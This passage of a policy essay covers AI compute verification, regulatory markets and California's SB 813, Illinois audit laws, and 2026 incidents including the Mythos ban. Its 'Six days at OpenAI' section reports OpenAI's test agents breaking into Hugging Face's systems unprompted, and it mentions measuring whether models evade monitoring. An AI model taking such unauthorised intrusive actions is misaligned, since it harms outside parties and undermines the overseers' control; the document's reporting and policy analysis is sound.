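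Another commenter concluded that a pause could not last as long as the plan assumed, which seems right. A limit on large runs can still slow the leading companies, but it leaves less time before someone can do the same with unmonitored chips. The disclosure also weakens the case for stopping chip production. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues suggested that the world might not yet have built the chips needed for dangerous AI.

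Some researchers would limit what models can do instead of the computation that goes into them. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan shared Anthropic's figures in response, but warned that loss doesn't capture the abilities models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches them to solve problems and carry out tasks. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

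Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including how capable the finished models are, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the development work AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators with access to the company's internal systems. These evaluators could learn far more than they could from a power meter. But this requires much more trust, and the United States and China are unlikely to give each other's inspectors such access soon.

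The distinction between training and use may also become less clear. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, models can increasingly gain ability from extra computation while they answer a question. If so, even a monitor that reliably recognized training would miss part of what an agreement was meant to limit.

### Who is asking for these tools

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." Senior executives were among the signers, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Pachocki signed the letter. It had 1,324 signers by August 2 (Willison, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

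The letter warns that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It therefore asks the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (quoted in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), but it does not call for a halt. This request is very close to the argument for building tools before a law requires them.

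The signers say that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure. The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company may do better by racing, whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. Verification could help because a company that knows its rivals have slowed down has less to fear from doing the same.

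Anthropic had already called for a coordinated agreement to pause or slow development that June (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). Its chief executive then set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). These include embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The signers work for companies that a limit would restrain, which counts in the letter's favor. However, the leading companies could also gain from a limit that kept their rivals from catching up.

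The US government has preferred voluntary measures, although several bills in Congress would go further. In September 2026 President Trump announced a voluntary safety pact and backed more data centers, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

A common objection to slowing down is that China would win the race. Lifland and colleagues answer that limits on American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer secrets to steal. This is plausible while Chinese companies are behind and depend partly on copying. If they caught up, it would no longer be true, and the United States would need an agreement with China it could verify.

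Supporters of open models have a different reason to worry. Most of the plans that Barnett and colleagues examined would restrict the publication of powerful models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. These restrictions would also prevent small companies and university researchers from studying and adapting the best models on their own computers.

### Credible limits and state power

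Governments are unlikely to stop training powerful models if they can't tell whether their rivals have stopped, and even less likely if the only reliable check is to close every large data center. Working verification tools would make a limit cheaper and easier to trust. They would also let negotiators say exactly how large a violation inspectors could detect, which was a point that opponents of the nuclear test ban were able to dispute for decades.

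The same tools could give governments dangerous powers. Barnett and colleagues concede that their measures would mean a "significant expansion of international governmental authority," although one of their reasons for a halt is that AI could help a small group seize power. They argue that narrow oversight now could prevent much more intrusive controls later. Their argument depends on governments keeping the oversight narrow. For example, a state could exempt its own military projects from a halt and end up with the only advanced AI in the country.

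Verification measures vary greatly in how easily a government could abuse them. A government that tracked AI researchers and monitored their computers could use the same system against critics. A remote switch in every chip could let a government punish a company for refusing an unrelated demand. A power meter couldn't be used for either purpose because it only records how much electricity a building uses.

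More sensitive sensors are riskier because they can leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights. Their own sensor took 10 million readings a second, but their classifier worked nearly as well with 256 times fewer. The meter that Kimpson and colleagues modeled needs only two readings a second. An agreement could require the slowest sensor that still detects training, to minimize what else inspectors could learn.

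The case for early work seems strong for meters, chip inventories and audits, but weak for remote shutdown. A government can already order a data center on its own territory to close, and cut off its electricity if the owner refuses. But it can't yet show a rival government that the data centers still running are not training new models.

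## Regulatory markets and California's law on independent verifiers

In a regulatory market, a government decides what results it wants, licenses private regulators to achieve them, and requires AI companies to buy oversight from one of those regulators. People who build tools for testing and monitoring AI would then have customers with a legal reason to pay.

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, proposed regulatory markets in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) and developed the idea further in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026). California's SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, shares several features with their proposal but doesn't require companies to buy anything.

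### How a regulatory market works

Hadfield and Clark give the example of testing whether frontier models could help someone make biological weapons. The scheme would work like this:

1. The government sets the outcome. Testing must justify high confidence that people trying to misuse a model could not get significant help in producing certain toxins.
2. It announces when it will license testing companies, and a date by which every frontier developer must have hired one.
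3. A group of experts judges the applicants and decides what counts as "high confidence" for now.
4. Each developer chooses a licensed company, pays it, and can later switch to another.
5. The experts keep evaluating the testing companies' methods and results. They can suspend or revoke the license of any company that falls short.

A government could also set the outcome as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and leave the methods to the private regulators. One of them might require carmakers to share driving data and use machine learning to find risky behavior. Unlike an ordinary auditor, who checks a company against rules that someone else wrote, a private regulator writes many of the rules and collects fines if the government allows it.

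A private regulator could work in several countries that disagree about the rules. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators that check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses jury-like panels. In their example, Canada licenses all seven, Japan rejects the panels, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the audits of training data. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries, although each country may set its own targets.

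### The technical and democratic deficits

Hadfield and Clark want regulatory markets to solve two problems. The first, which they call a technical deficit, is that legislatures and agencies can't turn goals such as safety into precise technical requirements fast enough. Most governments hope standards bodies will do this for them. But the main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, lets each company choose its own objectives and decide how to measure them.

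The other problem is a democratic deficit. Engineers write most of these standards, and many work for the companies that will use them. This was acceptable for steam boilers because everyone agreed on the goal of preventing explosions. It works less well for contested questions, such as when a hiring system is fair, because people cannot vote the engineers out. The standards are also hard for the public to access. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them, under a license that forbade sharing.

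China has shown that a government can write precise tests without a regulatory market. Its standard for chatbots requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark note that nobody knows yet how these requirements will affect the quality and cost of Chinese systems.

A regulatory market seems better suited to fixing the technical deficit than the democratic one. Several companies trying different tests will probably find better methods than a single agency would. But elected officials make the difficult choices only if they set a specific outcome. If a government asks for a "reasonably low" number of accidents, or lets an expert group define "high confidence", unelected people still decide how much risk the public should bear.

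### Paying customers for safety tools

After the 2008 financial crisis, governments made banks report far more about their trades and risks, and demand for compliance software grew. This is some evidence that legal duties create customers. Hadfield and Clark hope for a similar effect in AI, where one estimate they cite put safety at only 2% of research. They expect today's nonprofit testers either to attract larger donations or to become businesses that can raise money from investors.

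Competition would also give private regulators a reason to buy better tools. Suppose one of them runs 20 tests a year, and each test takes one person 12 months at $25,000 a month, or $300,000 in total. A tool that cut the work to three months would save $225,000 per test, or $4.5 million a year. The private regulator could pay a toolmaker $2 million and still undercut its competitors. If no one were required to buy tests, far fewer customers would find the tool worth that much.

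This works best for tools that make an existing requirement cheaper to meet. A private regulator would have less reason to pay for a tool that finds dangers the government hasn't asked about, because its competitors would not have to buy one. Such tools would sell only if the expert group kept raising its expectations.

Private regulators may also have too few customers. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, since each regulator needs several customers and must be at risk of losing them. Many banks and employers use AI, but few companies develop frontier models, so competition among regulators may be weakest for the models that worry people most.

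### The risk of lenient regulators

Private regulators are supposed to compete on price and convenience while all meeting the government's standard. But a company may prefer the regulator that examines it least closely, and if regulators relax their tests to win customers, they start a race to the bottom.

The threat of losing a license is meant to prevent this. Leniency pays only if:

extra fees > chance of losing the license × value of the license

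Suppose a private regulator's license is worth $40 million in future profits, and the regulator could earn an extra $3 million a year, after costs, by skipping difficult tests. If doing so carries a 5% chance of losing the license that year, the expected loss is $2 million, so skipping the tests is profitable. It stops being profitable when the chance reaches 7.5%, where the expected loss equals the $3 million gain.

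| Situation | Extra fees | Value of license | Leniency stops paying when the chance of losing the license exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several small customers | $3 million | $40 million | 7.5% |
| One very large customer | $15 million | $40 million | 37.5% |
| Owners plan to close or sell soon | $3 million | $10 million | 30% |

The government has to detect the leniency and then act on it. If inspectors detect it 30% of the time and the agency revokes the license in one of every five detected cases, a lenient private regulator has only a 6% chance of losing its license. An agency may also hesitate to punish one of only two private regulators, because half the industry would suddenly need a new one. Having few frontier developers therefore makes leniency harder to deter, both because each developer is a very valuable customer and because together they can support few private regulators.

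Hadfield and Clark take these risks seriously and give two examples. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the credit rating agencies that judged how safe investments were had no formal government oversight and were protected from liability for their errors. The US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own 737 MAX and had too little money to supervise the company properly. Hadfield and Clark answer that supervising five or ten private regulators should be easier than supervising 1,000 AI companies, and that competitors may report one another for cheating. They admit that their proposal can't supply the political will to regulate.

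Officials can judge a private regulator much more easily by common accidents than by rare disasters. If cars overseen by one private regulator crash twice as often as those overseen by another, officials will notice within about a year. But suppose poor testing would lead to a biological attack about once in 20 years. Most years would pass without an attack whether the testing was good or bad, so officials could learn little about the tester from a decade without one. They would have to examine the tests themselves, which requires the expertise they hoped private regulators would supply. They could ask a second team to try to break a sample of the models that a private regulator had approved. This would be expensive, but it is probably the only way to make the threat of losing a license credible.

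### Bounties or vigilant incentives

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study how a government should pay private regulators. Its model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, which gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most.

Each regulator first decides whether to be careful or careless. In the main example, a careful regulator catches unsafe companies 60% of the time but loses 1 unit of money without government help, while a careless one catches nobody and breaks even. Companies see how careful their regulator is, then choose whether to develop AI safely. An unsafe company works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one and is more likely to finish first and win a large prize, but it has a 60% risk of disaster. If a regulator catches it, it must slow to half the speed of a safe company.

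Paying every regulator the same amount would not help, since careless ones would also get the money. Bova and colleagues therefore compare two other schemes. Under a bounty, the government pays a regulator for catching unsafe companies. Under what they call vigilant incentives, it pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that failed to catch unsafe behavior. With a payment of 1.2 units, the regulators earn:

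| How companies behave | Careful, bounty | Careless, bounty | Careful, vigilant | Careless, vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The main result follows from the last row. Under bounty incentives, a careful regulator deters its companies from unsafe behavior, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. In the long run, regulators stop investing, and companies behave as if there were no regulation. Under vigilant incentives, a careful regulator keeps its payment because its companies are safe, while a careless one has to return the money.

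Vigilant incentives also have a weakness, visible in the first row. Once companies are safe whatever the regulator does, a careless regulator earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2. Some regulators then become careless and unsafe companies return, though many regulators in the model stay careful.

Bova and colleagues also found that direct government regulation with the same detection rate made companies safer than a regulatory market did. They still prefer the market in uncertain conditions, because private regulators stop investing where they can't deter companies, whereas the government in the model keeps regulating and slows useful work. This comparison seems unfair to governments, which can also stop regulating.

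The basic model also assumes that a disaster harms only the company that causes it. In one illustration, language models have an average disaster risk of 50%, and companies that skip precautions work four times as fast. Under these assumptions, regulation would mostly do more harm than good. When Bova and colleagues added harm to the public equal to 20% of the benefits of getting AI sooner, regulatory markets looked much better. The second version deserves more weight from anyone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe.

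The largest gap is that the model matches companies with regulators instead of letting companies choose, so it can't capture a race to the bottom. Yet Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more for regulators who will judge them favorably. Their scheme also requires a government that can discover what a regulator missed. It still seems sound to advise governments to reward private regulators for steady work and penalize them for missing dangers, but not to pay them per violation, which could also tempt them to invent violations.

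### SB 813's liability shield

Early versions of SB 813 offered companies protection from lawsuits to create demand for certification. Under the March 2025 version, California's attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the developer could have used the certificate as a complete defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct. Certification would have been voluntary, but many companies would have paid for that protection.

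Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), Fathom thought only a handful of organizations, including itself, were qualified. State Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, wanted independent experts to set standards that could keep up with the technology. A group of academics and civil society experts made a similar argument, adding that clear rules would help people trust AI enough to use it.

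In its analysis, the committee described a hypothetical company that notices serious safety problems in certified software for self-driving cars but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer for negligence. The shield would therefore have discouraged companies from looking for dangers once they had a certificate. The committee also predicted that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards, and doubted that the attorney general could monitor them.

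Groups that rarely agree opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good safety standards, so immunity was unnecessary. A coalition of technology and children's advocates objected to handing a public responsibility to private bodies. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague and that industry was excluded from the certifiers. TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred established standards bodies such as ISO.

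In April 2025, McNerney agreed to weaken the liability shield so that a certificate would create only a presumption that the developer had taken due care. An injured person could overcome that presumption with evidence. The committee then approved the bill 10 to 0, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

The January 2026 version replaced the attorney general with a new standards commission and renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs). It also dropped the liability presumption, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. By June, the bill called for a seven-member commission that would write two levels of standards, one for complying with state law and a higher one for best practice. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and all the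 other fields that use AI.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists the bill's supporters and opponents as of July. The consumer lawyers and advocates who had fought the liability shield were no longer among the opponents. TechNet still opposed the bill, but now because other states were writing their own versions and companies might face conflicting rules. Lawmakers later removed the commission and the two levels of standards. The Senate gave final approval on August 30, 37 to 0.

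Each change made the bill easier to pass and gave companies less reason to use it. The original shield would have encouraged companies to buy certificates, but it would also have protected them if they were careless. Removing it was probably right, but lawmakers didn't replace it with a requirement or any other strong incentive.

### What the signed law does

California's Government Operations Agency will decide who can be an IVO. The law gives the agency until January 1, 2028, to write the application requirements, the criteria for choosing IVOs, and the procedures for suspending or removing them (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The deadline is for the rules, so the first IVOs may come later. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

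Applicants must show that they can assess the risks of AI systems, employ enough technical experts, and stay independent of the companies they assess. They propose their own tests and methods, which leaves room for the experimentation that Hadfield and Clark want. An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result. This rule prevents an obvious bribe, but a company can still switch to another IVO the next year after a critical report.

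The law states that no company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California. The benefits of participating are small and uncertain. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI system, the company's audit under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a court could give it some weight or very little. A company may also gain some trust from customers, although the agency must announce that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

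| Feature of a regulatory market | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|
| Government sets the outcome for AI systems | No. The agency sets criteria for the verifiers |
| Government licenses competing private bodies | Partly. Any qualified auditor can apply, but nothing ensures that several will compete |
| Companies must buy oversight | No |
| Private regulators set and enforce requirements | No. IVOs only assess |
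| Government can remove bodies that fail | Yes, under procedures the agency has yet to write |

The 2025 version let the attorney general remove a certifier if a system it had certified caused significant harm. This resembled the vigilant incentives in Bova and colleagues' model, because a certifier could be penalized for dangers it missed. The signed law instead directs the agency to consider failures to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence. The agency could treat a badly missed danger as evidence of incompetence, and it would be wise to say so in its procedures.

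The law also requires little public disclosure. IVOs must report each year on their methods and on changes to their funding and governance, but they don't have to report what their assessments found, including which models did badly.

Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 the nation's first AI safety law of its kind. The law may become useful for identifying competent auditors, but it doesn't provide the buyers that a regulatory market also needs.

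### Illinois's required audits

The governor signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day as SB 813. It requires the Government Operations Agency to create a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. After that, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the law without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must avoid financial ties that would impair their independence and may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. They also cannot punish employees who report wrongdoing. The agency can remove violators from the registry and refer them to the attorney general.

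Registration is easier than becoming an IVO, which requires demonstrated expertise, but it could still be expensive. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors had to cover $5 million through fees, each would owe $100,000 a year, which could exclude small nonprofits and university teams. The legislature could avoid this by paying part of the cost.

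Illinois instead began by creating demand for audits. Its SB 315 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the version the legislature passed, auditors get access to whatever they reasonably need. Their reports must describe any important failures to comply and assess the developer's internal controls. State officials can read the reports, and the developer must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

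The Illinois audits test compliance more than safety. A developer has to write a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and the auditor checks whether it did. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, a private regulator would have to show that its customers achieved an outcome the government had chosen.

| Measure | Must companies hire an auditor? | How auditors qualify | Date |
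|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The state designates IVOs | Rules by January 1, 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Auditors register with the state | Registry by January 1, 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year | Auditors follow generally accepted standards | Audits from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Large frontier developers, twice a year | A federal center licenses IVOs | Not law |

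The Illinois and California laws could work well together. Illinois requires audits but relies on general auditing standards, which include little guidance on examining a frontier model. California is writing criteria for competent AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. A developer could choose a California IVO for its Illinois audit, and Illinois officials could encourage this. However, the first Illinois audits may be due before California has designated any IVOs.

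The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that a Republican and a Democrat in the US House released in June 2026, would combine the two approaches. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and could revoke their licenses. Large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year to check their compliance with the law and judge whether their safety measures were adequate. This is the closest of the four to a regulatory market, although the IVOs would refer problems to the government instead of imposing requirements themselves.

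Trade groups have argued that the auditing profession isn't ready. In a letter against AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups called the system of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards and resources. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this might explain why several California bills had lost their audit requirements. By July 2026 the state had not enacted an audit requirement.

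The letter's point is valid, and a good reason to prepare auditors before requiring audits. But the same two groups also opposed the July version of SB 813, the bill meant to supply criteria for auditors. One of their reasons was the commission's limited expertise, and lawmakers later removed the commission. As with Europe's methane rules, a better indication of what they want will be whether they still object to required audits once California has published its criteria.

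Anthropic has moved toward supporting required testing. In 2024 it wanted governments and companies to experiment with outside testing before deciding on the standards. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models should have to pass tests by a qualified third party, as airplanes do, and that the government should be able to block a model that fails. Anthropic's accompanying framework suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators. Such funding would address capture more directly than SB 813 does. If all developers paid into a fund and an agency assigned the evaluators, no developer could reward a lenient evaluator with more business. Evaluators would compete less, however, since developers could no longer choose the cheapest or most efficient one.

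### Certification and insurance without a mandate

Some companies pay for outside checks that no law requires. Hadfield and Clark note that frontier developers have gone from relying entirely on their own staff to working with METR and Apollo Research. In 2023 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to examine whether its models could speed up work on biological weapons. Some demand therefore exists already, but the developer decides what to test, whom to hire and often how much to publish, and it can skip an outside check if it expects bad results.

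Customers can create stronger demand by putting safety requirements in contracts. After the Rana Plaza garment factory in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, European retailers including H&M joined an agreement on factory safety that outside arbitrators could enforce, as Clark and Hadfield describe. American retailers set up a separate scheme with its own standards and inspections. Neither scheme needed a new law in the retailers' home countries. But the retailers had a lot of power over their suppliers, and the disaster had publicly embarrassed them. A hospital that wants to use one of a few leading AI models has much less power to insist on an audit.

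Certification could also help a company stand out. Bova and colleagues suggest that developers might pay more for a respected evaluator if customers could see that its tests were more reliable than a rival evaluator's. Without common standards, however, customers would find it difficult to tell a demanding certificate from an easy one. SB 813 may help, because a company could advertise that its auditor had met the state's criteria. But if easy and demanding IVOs carry the same title, a company has little reason to pay for a demanding one.

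Insurance is another possible source of demand. Suppose a developer pays $10 million a year for insurance against lawsuits, and an audit costs $500,000. If a good result lowers the premium by 10%, the developer saves $1 million and comes out $500,000 ahead. The insurer has a reason to want honest tests because, unlike the developer, it would lose money by accepting a lenient auditor.

This depends on developers being liable when their systems cause harm. The complete defense in the first version of SB 813 would have weakened the demand for insurance, since a company that can't lose a negligence case has little to insure against. Insurance also works better for common losses, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong prices, than for catastrophes. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and the damage from one could exceed what any insurer can pay. Compulsory insurance,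 which is on Green-Lowe's list of orphaned policies, would create more buyers but would not solve either problem.

California could create some demand for IVO assessments through its own purchases. The California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out in 2025 that certification might be valuable to government procurement officers even without legal immunity. SB 813 doesn't tell state agencies to prefer systems that an IVO has assessed, but a later rule could. Developers that wanted to sell to the state would then have a reason to hire IVOs, which would give IVOs a reason to invest in better tests.

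## Public alarm after the AI incidents of 2026

Public alarm is another possible source of demand for safety tools. A regulatory market works only if a government already wants to act, and people who build tools early often expect an accident or scandal to persuade it to. The United States had two serious alarms about AI in 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model worried officials in the spring, and in July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked another company. By early December, these alarms had led to a brief ban, a voluntary pact and many bills, but no federal law on frontier models.

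### Chatham House's three crises

In March 2026, a month before Mythos, the London think tank Chatham House published *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study of how a crisis could lead to international rules on AI. The study argues that governments will not agree on binding limits in normal times. The United States sees no reason to restrain its own companies by treaty, China will not let outsiders inspect its models' weights, and smaller countries mostly want access to the technology. A crisis might briefly make agreement possible, because doing nothing would suddenly look worse than cooperating.

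The study compares three past crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 wiped out more than $2 trillion in assets and hit all the major economies at once. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond. Governments then adopted the Basel III rules on bank capital and turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board, although poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

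In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked people's files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre helped coordinate the response, and the government later centralized its handling of cyberattacks. Little changed internationally, because no international body had the authority or a plan.

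COVID-19 was by far the deadliest of the three, with more than 7 million deaths in the official count and an estimated 19 to 36 million excess deaths. Yet countries mostly improvised their own responses, argued about the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. The agreement the World Health Assembly later adopted still has no binding commitments on sharing vaccines or paying for preparedness.

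Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. They therefore want countries to draft agreements in advance, with the main obligations settled and other parts left open to fit the crisis. Their precedent is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that phases down HFCs, a group of refrigerant gases. A full American draft was ready years before countries adopted the amendment in Kigali in 2016. They also want AI safety institutes to have a formal role in emergencies, and governments to invest in evaluations and ways to shut models down.

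That is close to the case for building tools early, but WannaCry also shows that a finished tool can go unused. Microsoft had released a fix for the weakness two months before the attack, but many organizations, including parts of the health service, had not installed it.

### How often disasters change policy

Three cases cannot show how often a crisis leads to new rules, and Wilkinson and colleagues, who picked theirs for variety, do not claim to have made a full survey. All three cases are famous, and estimating the rate would also require crises that people have forgotten because they led to no new rules.

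Their explanation is also hard to disprove. An institution did exist for COVID-19, since the World Health Organization had an emergency committee and a response plan. Wilkinson and colleagues correctly say that it was weak and could not enforce anything. But someone who judges an institution's strength after seeing how the crisis went will nearly always find that the strong ones did well. The Kigali amendment isn't really evidence about crises either, since it followed years of diplomacy rather than a sudden disaster.

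Larger comparisons are less encouraging. Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues studied 85 countries over eight years in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (2021). Countries with more frequent or more severe floods, storms and earthquakes did not generally improve their disaster policies more than others did. The political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *Focusing events, mobilization, and agenda setting* (1998). He found that such events can mobilize interest groups and change what policymakers discuss, but that the effect varies greatly with the type of event and how well organized the people concerned are.

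Natural disasters may be a poor guide to AI accidents, because a company can be blamed for an AI accident, which gives legislators an obvious target. Still, the default expectation after a disaster should be a lot of discussion and no lasting change. Birkland's work on organized groups suggests that preparation may improve the odds of lasting change, but nobody has measured by how much.

### The Mythos ban

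Officials became alarmed about Mythos before it had caused any known disaster. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave some large companies early access. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that these companies warned that its hacking skills could undermine the security of critical American infrastructure. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies do with medicines.

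Figures close to Silicon Valley objected, and in early June the White House issued a much milder executive order. It set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later, the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public. For Mythos, it cited a vulnerability that Anthropic said was common to many openly available models. Officials lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of June.

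The government had moved from a voluntary process to a worldwide ban and back within a month, probably in part because it had few options between the two. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had more AI expertise than any other part of the government, and outside groups such as METR could examine individual models. But Leicht and Phillips-Robins judge that neither the government nor outside testers were ready to evaluate models on a large scale before release. There was no published standard for how much hacking ability was too much, or for what a company could do to get a ban lifted.

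Having time to prepare helped most in practice. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and others used a private version of Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers could exploit them, and a few weeks' head start may have been enough. Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that a model that helped people make biological weapons would be much harder to deal with, because vaccines, stockpiles and disease surveillance take far longer to prepare than a software fix. A good test of such a model would be of limited use to a country that had not already built its defenses.

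### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, without being told to, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible.

METR soon called for independent investigations of the worst incidents of this kind. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thought investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete records of what happened, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

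OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had access to information about the incident for six days in July and August, and published a 91-page report on August 26. Platformer notes that OpenAI voluntarily disclosed more than any law required. The researchers worked on site at OpenAI and took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

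The inquiry's researchers did accept about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, which they used to run the company's models (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). The model they used came from the same family as one that had been involved in the attack.

The size of the bill shows how much of the work AI did, but a government could end this kind of dependence cheaply. An agency that ran 20 such inquiries a year would spend about $8 million on AI. Choosing a model would be harder, because investigators may not want OpenAI's model to help judge OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI would be unlikely to want its confidential records sent to Anthropic or Google. An agency could avoid both problems by running a downloadable model on its own computers, if one were good enough.

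### The dispute over independence

Senator Richard Blumenthal, Democrat of Connecticut, objected more to the limits on what the researchers could see. In a letter released on September 9 (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026), he cited a report in *The New York Times* that OpenAI had dictated the terms, allowed data from only one week and limited other access. Researchers outside the inquiry had since reported activity by OpenAI's agents lasting several weeks. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused any request for information and called for mandatory independent audits. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) likewise describes the inquiry as incomplete and limited in scope.

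OpenAI had set terms for METR before, when METR reviewed how the company tested its downloadable model gpt-oss. METR (2025) disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its text to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI also defined which recommendations were in scope.

The 2026 report is still useful despite these limits. METR and Redwood depend on their reputations, the researchers were not paid for a favorable result, and the findings were embarrassing enough for senators to quote them against OpenAI. The report seems to be good evidence about the period it covers, but it is poor evidence that nothing important happened outside that period, which OpenAI chose. In an outside investigation, who chooses what to examine matters more than who pays for the computing.

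In an article quoted by Common Dreams, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, argue that the United States needs a federal body for AI similar to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the power to compel documents and testimony. After a crash, an aircraft manufacturer cannot choose which week of data the board may examine. Arnold and Llerena add that no agency currently has both the mandate and the expertise, so the only people who examined the breach did so with OpenAI's consent. The new body could still hire METR, which would then work for the government.

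Investigators also need employees to feel free to talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, one of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Either way, employees who want to help an outside investigator now have reason to consult a lawyer first.

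### From the breach to the hearing

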